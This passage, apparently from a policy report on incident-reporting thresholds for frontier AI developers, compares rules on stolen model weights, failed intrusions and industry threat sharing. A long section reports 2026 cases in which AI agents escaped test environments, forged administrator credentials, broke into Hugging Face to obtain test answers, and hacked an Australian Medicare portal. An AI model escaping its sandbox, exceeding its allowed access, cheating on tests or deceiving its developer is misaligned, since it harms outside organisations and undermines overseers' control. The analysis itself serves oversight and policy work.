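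In an earlier version of the voluntary policy, Anthropic promised to tell "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. This depended on the model's capabilities, so the government would have learned that Anthropic had a model worth stealing, but would not necessarily have learned of a theft.

Google's framework has a similar trigger. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate authorities. A theft might meet this test indirectly, because Google's filters and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy, and the company could conclude that a risk it had previously controlled was now unmitigated. However, the sentence describes an assessment of a model's abilities, and "aim" leaves Google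 free not to share. The policy would not cover a stolen model below the critical level.

*Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared the frameworks of five of these companies with the EU code. The institute also looked for published procedures for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The assessment did not cover Microsoft. The search predates Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents, so it is out of date for those two companies. OpenAI told the institute that its response plans contained "escalation thresholds", which suggests the company has internal criteria that outsiders can't see.

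xAI's August 2025 framework does say that the company would notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event. A theft by a group that was preparing an attack could qualify. A theft by an unknown intruder probably would not, because xAI would have no evidence of what the intruder planned to do.

| Developer | What would lead it to tell a government | Its own public threshold for stolen weights |
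|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A legal duty; until February 2026, also a model that needed stronger protection | None found |
| OpenAI | A legal duty, or a judgement that contact is advisable | None |
| Google DeepMind | A model at a critical capability level that poses an unmitigated risk | None found |
| Meta | No trigger found | None found |
| Microsoft | No trigger found | None found |
| xAI | An imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | None found |

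No public threshold for attempted theft turned up for any of the six either.

The law may discourage developers from promising to disclose more than it requires. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, so a lawyer would advise the company to keep any promise to report every attempted theft out of that document. The company could still make that promise in a separate voluntary policy, which is where OpenAI and Anthropic say they describe practices that go beyond the law.

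Google has kept a single framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, tentatively welcomes that choice but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. The criticism also applies to incident reporting, because Google alone would decide whether a theft had made a risk "unmitigated".

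### What Anthropic wants the law to require

Anthropic has proposed a stricter rule than the three states have adopted. Its June 2026 framework for legislation recommends that developers report any "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" to a government agency, whether or not anyone has been hurt (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would have to report within 15 days of discovering the incident, or of learning facts that would lead them to reasonably believe it had occurred. The rule would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion.

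Saturday's theft would be reportable under Anthropic's proposal, but Thursday's blocked transfer would not. The proposal's definition leaves out unauthorised access, which the FRONTIER Act includes, and the proposal allows five times as long to report as that bill does. A model that copied its own weights out would be covered, because the definition includes exfiltration regardless of who does it. A failed attempt by a model would be covered only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

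Anthropic treats distillation attacks separately. It wants developers to monitor for them and governments to create channels through which developers can report known attacks to the agency and to each other. It suggests no reporting deadline or minimum size.

Anthropic could promise to make the same reports voluntarily, but it has some reason to wait for a law. Unlike a voluntary promise, the proposal would exempt reports from public-records requests and bind Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic has also signed the EU code, which already gives it five days to report stolen weights to the AI Office.

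### What customers are told

A business that sends personal data to a developer's model normally has a data-processing agreement with the developer. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the minimum terms for these agreements. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security "leading to" the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The developer must tell the customer about a breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it.

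This duty applies to breaches of any severity. If a fault exposes ten email addresses, the developer must tell the customer whose users are affected. The customer then decides whether to notify its regulator. It must do so within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

The 2025 versions of Microsoft's and Google's standard agreements use almost the same definition but extend it to other customer data. Microsoft calls such a breach a "Security Incident" and Google calls it a "Data Incident". Both companies promise to notify customers promptly and without undue delay, but neither sets a deadline in hours. Microsoft's definition of "security incident" is therefore much narrower than the one in the US health rules, which includes attempts.

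Failed attacks fall outside these definitions because they cause no loss or disclosure. Some agreements also exclude them explicitly. Google's data-processing terms for advertisers, for example, exclude unsuccessful attempts such as failed logins, pings, port scans and denial-of-service attacks. The exclusion also covers repeated failures by a determined attacker, as do the standing notices in US health contracts.

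European regulators expect an organisation to investigate promptly when it gets a warning of a possible breach. They consider it "aware" of the breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Tuesday's login alert would therefore start an investigation, but it would lead to a notice only if the developer became reasonably certain that the intruder had reached a customer's data.

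None of this normally covers model weights, which belong to the developer and aren't customer data. Suppose an intruder copies both a support spreadsheet with ten customers' email addresses and the weights of the model those customers use. The developer has to tell the customers about the spreadsheet but can leave the weights out of the notice. Yet the theft of the weights may put the customers at greater risk, because the thief can use the copy to work out attacks on the model they rely on.

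There are exceptions. If a customer has paid the developer to adapt a model using the customer's own documents, the agreement may treat the adapted weights as customer data. European data protection authorities have also said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, since someone may be able to extract some of that data from it. The theft of such a model could itself be a personal data breach. But the developer of a general-purpose model is usually responsible for the training data, so it would owe notice to a regulator, and possibly to the people whose data was used, rather than to its business customers.

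### Sharing threats with competitors

Developers can also share information with each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the pilot (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and xAI is not one of them.

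The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards;
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers are and how they work;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The second category includes attempts to steal weights, as well as suspicious logins that the developer thinks came from someone who wanted the weights. After Thursday's blocked transfer, the developer could give the other five companies the intruder's internet addresses and methods. Those companies could then search their own logs for the same intruder and might find that the intruder had already got in.

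Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and preparing for incidents. This reassures companies that competitors won't exploit their bad news commercially. The Forum says that sharing in the first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe them or say how many reports members exchanged. The Future of Life Institute had found the details of the agreement's implementation unclear in 2025, and the Forum's account clarifies only some of them.

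In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing of this kind from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum argues that "precursor events", including anomalies, near misses and false positives, often don't meet the threshold for formal reports and are generally better suited to voluntary channels.

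The Forum argues that a broad duty to report could bury serious reports under minor ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. Companies would also share less with each other if sharing could create a duty to report. It also argues that deadlines shouldn't assume a company has already found the cause of an incident.

In the power grid, each utility writes its own test for an attempt, which supports the point about vague definitions. The grid's experience gives less support to voluntary channels, which FERC considered and rejected. The objection about deadlines is a good argument against requiring a full report in 72 hours, but it doesn't apply to a first notice of a few sentences.

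The brief doesn't say whether an attempted weight theft is a precursor event. It could be one, since no weights were stolen. But an intruder who has opened the weight file has already defeated most of the developer's defences, and it would be odd to group that with a false alarm. The classification matters because the pilot shares information among the companies, and the Forum is still exploring how to share it with governments. An agency might therefore never hear of a near miss that all six companies knew about.

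The Forum also wants to limit reports that its own members would have to make. This doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason to seek evidence from outside the industry on how well the voluntary channel works.

### What developers have disclosed

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The public found out from the New York Times in July 2024. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they didn't announce the intrusion publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties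 to a foreign government.

OpenAI's reasoning in 2023 closely matches the customer contracts, which require disclosure when someone's data is lost. The company disclosed much sooner in November 2025, after an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some users of OpenAI's developer platform, but no conversations or passwords. OpenAI received the affected data from Mixpanel on 25 November and published a notice within about two days. The model designs involved in the 2023 incident were probably worth far more to a competitor or a foreign government than a list of email addresses, but the public did not learn of that incident for more than a year.

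Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would have required a report of the 2023 intrusion, because the intruder got no access to weights. The proposed rule under the critical infrastructure law might have, if the loss of confidential designs counted as substantial.

Developers have been most willing to publicise distillation attacks. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so the disclosure covered an attack in progress as well as completed ones.

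Anthropic also had its own reasons to publish. In the post, it named competitors and used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. The information may still be accurate and useful to other developers. But when companies choose which attacks to reveal, nobody can use the public record to estimate how often attacks happen.

Outsiders have sometimes learned of thefts through court cases. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described the computers that train Google's models, not the models' weights.

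The two weight leaks that RAND cites became known because the weights were posted online. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and somebody posted them within about a week. In 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the person who took the weights wanted to share them, whereas a foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret.

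None of the six companies appears to have publicly reported an outsider breaking in and trying to copy model weights, successfully or not. Perhaps nobody has tried, though that is hard to believe given how valuable the weights are. Every attempt may also have failed early, or the companies may have kept quiet, as American law mostly allows. The AI Office could know more from signatories of the EU code, but their reports to it are confidential.

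## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to disclose that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most incident reporting rules are designed for companies reporting attacks on themselves. In these cases the developer was the source of the attack, and the victim often knew less about it than the developer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

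Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. In mid-July its security team found intruders in part of its production systems and removed them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It could tell that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model powered them or whose they were.

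The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them between 11 and 13 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connected them to Hugging Face the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

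OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later it added that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. On 26 August it released a 37-page technical report. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

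The most important warning signs came before that week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents had overloaded an internal service. Staff repaired the service and resumed the tests, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. OpenAI therefore had a confirmed escape more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that covered only harm to outsiders would not have required OpenAI to report it.

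### Whether California's law required a report

California was the only one of the three states whose frontier AI law was already in force. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the attack. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, but the agents had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. That left only the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its own developer.

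The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer. In favour of reporting, Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

OpenAI's August account contains stronger evidence. Agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal systems, and a forged credential passes its holder off as somebody else. The law refers to subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring", most of which are software. That would weaken any reply from OpenAI that the agents had fooled software and not its staff.

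The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, because as far as they knew nobody had designed the hacking test to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI has some grounds to disagree, because by its own description the test prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had therefore asked the models to break through defences, though not to deceive it.

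The last condition, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but say that most improvements in AI do the same. They think an attack with no injuries and little financial loss is too far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the law describes.

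The best counterargument is that this condition concerns what an incident reveals about future danger, not how much harm it did. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents did both. California could also quote OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot" and said that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

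The state would still have to connect the attack to harm on the required scale. It could argue that agents able to break into a large technology company without human direction are more likely to cause a disaster at a hospital or a power station. OpenAI could answer that the attack revealed an existing danger and didn't increase it. That answer is weak, because revealing an existing danger is almost the only way an incident can "demonstrate" a risk, but a court might still find the connection too speculative.

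Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, also think the attack probably fell below the states' thresholds. The August evidence makes the question closer than it looked in July, mainly on deception. A cautious developer would have filed a report anyway, since a short statement takes little work and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

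A report under California's law might not have revealed much. It must include a few basic facts, such as whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model, but not a history of earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena listed questions officials would need answered, including whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered that question voluntarily in August, when it described the warnings from May.

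The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits this attack better than it fits a human theft of weights, because the model's "involvement" plainly led to the breach. If the five-day deadline ran from 20 July, a report to the AI Office would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI could object that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

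### What the victim owed and what the developer owed

Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties "as required". It might owe notices to customers or individuals if the attack had exposed their data, but it could not have told them who was responsible.

OpenAI knew which models had carried out the attack, how they had got out and which other services they had entered. Other companies could use that information to search their own systems, and a regulator could use it to judge whether the models were safe to run. Yet OpenAI may have had no duty under US law to report any of it. Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule requires reports on internal models or incidents.

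Even a successful claim under California's law would not have guaranteed Hugging Face a warning, because reports under that law go to a state agency, not to the organisation that the model attacked. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a model's unauthorised access to an outside system more clearly, but those reports would go to the Commerce Department. Hugging Face didn't depend on a warning because it had detected the attack itself, but the Australian government did depend on one.

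### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, didn't notice the break-in.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. In the terms used for human attackers, this was a successful attack that did little harm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says it may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

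Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events shown in documents that the government later gave to parliament. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its past tests and training, and by 12 August it had recorded the break-in internally. It did not email Services Australia until 10 September, when it used an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

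The form of the notice probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI's email concerned a "security vulnerability", and the agency treated it as one, spending several days checking that the flaw was real. OpenAI used an inbox where outside researchers would normally report weaknesses, but it was reporting that its own software had already exploited one, which called for a different response and a more senior recipient. A rule that sets a deadline but doesn't name a recipient would not solve this problem.

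According to the same documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before turning to the Medicare site. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had said the agent's contact with the institute and two state bodies appeared "entirely normal" because it had obtained only public information. Both accounts can be true, since Marles was describing what the agent obtained and the documents also describe what it tried to obtain. Under a rule based on outcomes, the institute would have nothing to report, but a rule covering attempts might treat the institute and the Medicare site as targets of the same attack.

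OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it better "to inform even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

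### Which Australian duties applied

OpenAI appears to have had no legal duty to tell the Australian government. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The reporting duty in Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) begins with a ransomware payment, and nobody paid a ransom here, so the duty did not arise. It applies to organisations with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million, according to McGrathNicol's *AI-driven threats and rising regulatory demands*. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) made the law sound broader by referring to new laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Australia's reporting rules for critical infrastructure bind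 whoever is responsible for the infrastructure, not the developer of a model that attacks it.

Services Australia had duties under Australia's data breach scheme, which covers personal information. An organisation that suspects a serious breach has 30 days to assess it. There was no evidence that the AI agent had reached personal information, so Services Australia probably didn't have to notify the privacy regulator or any individuals. An internal briefing for its minister on 18 September concluded that the break-in had no regulatory implications.

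The agency's own record on deadlines is poor. Auditors found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the regulator 50 days or more after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI sent its email 29 days after making its internal record. The auditors also recommended that other organisations give the agency timely notice of breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. Such a rule would not have covered this case, because there is no evidence that the AI agent took any identifiers.

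Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Even if the intrusion were a crime, the developer would not necessarily have to disclose it.

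### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Its models entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing after the company unintentionally gave them internet access, according to a summary by Sibenco. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic could have made the same argument as OpenAI under California's law, because unauthorised access to somebody else's computer is not by itself a critical safety incident.

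On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One action involved malicious code, which an outside party rejected. The developer's controls had not stopped the attempt. California's law would not require a report of such an attempt unless it met the conditions for deception. It could be a near miss under Moran's bill, which lists a third party's conduct as an example of luck, but only if the harm had been reasonably likely and the risk serious. An outside tester might see such an attempt before the developer does, but the state laws do not require testers to report it.

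OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins all happened during tests, so whether they must be reported depends heavily on how a rule words its exclusion for tests. California's exclusion clearly doesn't apply to the Medicare test, since OpenAI had asked the agent to research health spending. But the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing could exempt all of these cases from that bill's reporting requirement.

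Excluding some tests from reporting rules is reasonable. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount, so a duty to report every instance would produce a great many reports. But the case for an exclusion assumes that the behaviour stays inside the test, and in OpenAI's test it reached Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

Arnold and Llerena add that the models a company uses internally are often more capable than those it sells, and may run with fewer safeguards. Both were true in the Hugging Face attack. A law that covers only released products, or excludes all testing, therefore leaves out the setting where a new model is most likely to do something its developer didn't expect.

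### When the developer finds out late

The two OpenAI cases followed very different timetables.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June, US time |
| Victim detected it | During the week of 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |

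A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have required a Medicare report by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August. OpenAI had not reported by either date, so either deadline would have brought the news forward by at least two weeks. Neither would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found the break-in. A deadline counted from the break-in would have passed before anyone knew there was something to report.

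Earlier discovery depends on monitoring. OpenAI has systems that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got in. OpenAI is judging its own tool in hindsight, but the estimate suggests that requiring monitoring could do more to provide early warning than shortening the reporting deadline.

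Discovering an incident late also depends on having kept old records. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 processors, costing more than US$500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A developer that deleted its test logs after a month could not have found the Medicare break-in, so it would have had nothing to report under any rule triggered by discovery.

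### New promises and Australia's proposed law

After the attacks, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Kwon said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and send them regular updates.

In September OpenAI also set deadlines for telling the public. It would disclose incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12, according to press coverage quoted in the Australian documents. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the deadlines do little to limit how long it can take to decide. Anthropic told the inquiry that it would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity by its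 models. Both companies said they would welcome a compulsory rule.

On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and said that AI companies would have to report breaches. The review itself was more tentative. It recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it.

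"Misaligned behaviour" could cover much more than break-ins. It would probably include the agent's failed attempt at the health institute and the escape that OpenAI's staff saw in May. Read literally, it would also include a model cheating on a harmless coding exercise, so the legislation will need a threshold.

A parliamentary committee has since recommended clear reporting deadlines for frontier developers. It also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on compulsory reports of possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company on the evidence they found. This protection is similar to the one in Moran's bill. It would matter more for attacks by AI agents than for ordinary breaches, because a developer reporting its own agent's attack may be describing an offence.

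## Where reporting thresholds should differ

Australia has yet to choose a reporting threshold for its planned law, and the US Congress has not settled on one either. The table applies seven existing or proposed rules to six events. It assumes a large US developer that sells a commercial model to federal agencies, has signed the EU code and keeps its weights on a system that holds no government data or defence documents. The third and fourth rows match the events of Thursday and Saturday in the hypothetical intrusion, except that here the developer can show the intruder reached no government data. A "yes" or "no" may mean "probably yes" or "probably no".

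| Event | GSA clause | DFARS | CIRCIA (2024 proposal) | SB 53 | EU Code | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked password guessing | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unexplained valid login | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weight transfer blocked after an intruder reached the storage | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Weights copied, no known harm | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
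| Model tries to copy its own weights and fails | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Distillation by mass querying | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Password guessing and distillation, in the first and last rows, have the same answers for different reasons. Password guesses are very common and usually harmless. A distillation campaign can give a competitor valuable abilities, but most of these rules require a break-in or some harm, and the copier uses accounts that the developer opened.

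The rules differ most on theft of the model weights. Under the GSA clause, DFARS and SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report that somebody has copied its weights. The GSA clause and DFARS would require a report if the developer stored the weights alongside government or defence data. Where the weights are stored is a poor basis for a threshold, because the theft would be just as dangerous either way.

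### What each trigger costs and misses

The volume of reports depends strongly on which events trigger a report. Suppose a developer's systems record 50,000 blocked logins and 200 authentication alerts on an average day. Analysts can explain most of the alerts, but two a day become suspicions they can't resolve. The developer confirms four intrusions a year.

| Trigger | Reports a year | Reports per confirmed intrusion | Hours of work at four hours each |
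|---|---|---|---|
| Every blocked login | 18.25 million | About 4.6 million | 73 million |
| Every authentication alert | 73,000 | 18,250 | 292,000 |
| Every unresolved suspicion | 730 | About 183 | 2,920 |
| Every confirmed intrusion | 4 | 1 | 16 |

In their 2023 contracting proposal, the federal agencies allowed four hours of work for each submission. At that rate, reporting every alert would occupy about 146 people full time, while reporting every unresolved suspicion would occupy one or two.

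Software could send the reports of blocked logins automatically, but the agency would still need about 150 officials to read them, at one minute each. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report a developer submits, so this trigger would be unworkable under the bill. In the hypothetical intrusion, the reports would also include Monday's failed guesses but omit the important event, Tuesday's entry, because the attacker used a correct password.

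An alert trigger would catch Tuesday's login despite the analyst's wrong assumption about the travelling engineer, because the developer would have to report the alert regardless. But the agency would receive it among 73,000 others and would know less than the analyst did, since an official in Washington generally can't telephone the engineer as the developer can. The trigger would also miss any intruder who sets off no alert.

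With a trigger based on unresolved suspicions, the developer does the first round of checking. If twelve developers had the same figures, an agency would receive 8,760 reports a year, or one an hour. That is a heavy load, but a well-staffed office could handle it. The weakness is that this trigger relies on analysts to close alerts correctly. Tuesday's login would not have triggered a report, because the analyst wrongly resolved the suspicion within minutes.

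Reports of confirmed intrusions are few and reliable, but they come late. In the timetable used earlier, the developer noticed strange traffic on Monday and confirmed the theft on Friday. If the rule required a report only after confirmation, other developers would lose four days they could have used to search their own logs for the same intruder. The rule would also leave out failed attempts from outside and intrusions that nobody ever confirms.

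The value of an early warning determines whether about 180 false alarms for each real intrusion is too many. If each report costs $1,000 in staff time across the developer and the agency, the suspicion trigger costs $182,500 per real intrusion and the alert trigger costs $18.25 million. Suppose each intrusion would otherwise end in the theft of a model worth $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4. The suspicion trigger would then pay for itself if it improved the chance of preventing the theft by about 0.23 percentage points. The alert trigger would have to improve it by about 23 points, which is hard to believe of an alert that nobody has examined.

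If only one intrusion in four targeted the weights, those figures rise to about 0.9 and 94 points. The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to the public, which would strengthen the case for reporting, and the serious reports that officials might overlook while reading the others, which would weaken it.

### Why most alerts are harmless

Real systems also face far more failed attacks than any agency could review individually. Microsoft's 2024 *Digital Defense Report* says the company blocked 7,000 password attacks a second over the previous year, or about 600 million a day across its customers.

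Alerts have a different problem. Attacks are so rare among ordinary records that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson explained this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a system that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to attacks. If detection software catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2 per cent of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the software could wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000.

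Better software would remove only some of these alarms, because software can detect an unusual login but often only a person can find out why it happened. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The interviewees attributed most alarms to "benign triggers", meaning that the software had correctly detected unusual activity that had an innocent explanation, such as an engineer logging in while on holiday. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured error rate.

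Analysts who see many harmless alerts may miss a real one. In 2013 the US retailer Target received automated warnings about malware on its network, but its staff didn't act on them in time to stop thieves from taking about 40 million customers' card numbers. A duty to investigate certain alerts by a deadline would have addressed this failure more directly than a duty to report every alert, which wouldn't have made the staff more attentive and might have given them more paperwork.

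### The asset, the attacker and the distance travelled

A developer whose model weights are stolen can't warn the victims itself, because the model could be used against anyone. That is a good reason for it to tell a government that can prepare hospitals, banks and other likely targets. A hospital that loses medical records can identify the patients in the stolen file and warn them. This difference matters more than the one drafters often cite to justify special treatment for model weights, which is that a developer can't recall a stolen copy, because nobody can recall leaked medical records either.

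A shorter deadline for reporting a completed theft may help catch the thief, but it doesn't get the model weights back. This is also a reason for the threshold to include serious attempts and suspicions, so that reports are required before the copying finishes.

These arguments apply only to models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a break-in at the server that holds them gives a thief nothing new. Old models also become less important as better ones spread. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it. The Under Secretary could therefore exempt older models from reporting but couldn't add a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Moran's bill is more flexible because its thresholds can be based on capabilities.

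The most useful test for whether an attempted attack should be reported is how far the attacker got. Engineers can usually determine this from logs without guessing at motives, and the test excludes nearly all attempts. In the example, almost none of the 18.25 million blocked logins would have come from someone who had already reached the system that stores the weights.

The test can exclude useful information. A new technique may be worth knowing about even if one company stops it at the first barrier, because the next target may have weaker defences. Voluntary reporting suits that case better, since the company has to judge whether the technique is new, and a regulator could not easily detect a failure to report it.

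A threshold based on distance also needs a short deadline. Thursday's blocked transfer came about two days before Saturday's theft. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on Sunday, after the intruder had taken the whole file. A 24-hour deadline would have required a report by Friday. The agency might still not have found the second stolen account within a day, but it could have warned the developer about an intruder it recognised.

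The attacker's capability is a weaker test. A foreign intelligence service is more likely than an amateur to try again and to keep the theft secret. But attribution can take months, and victims often get it wrong or never finish it. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about its 2023 intrusion partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual. If a law excused attacks by amateurs, a developer that wasn't sure who had attacked it could assume it was an amateur and not report. Evidence of a capable attacker should therefore shorten the deadline or bring in another agency, but a lack of such evidence shouldn't excuse the developer from reporting.

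### When a model is the attacker

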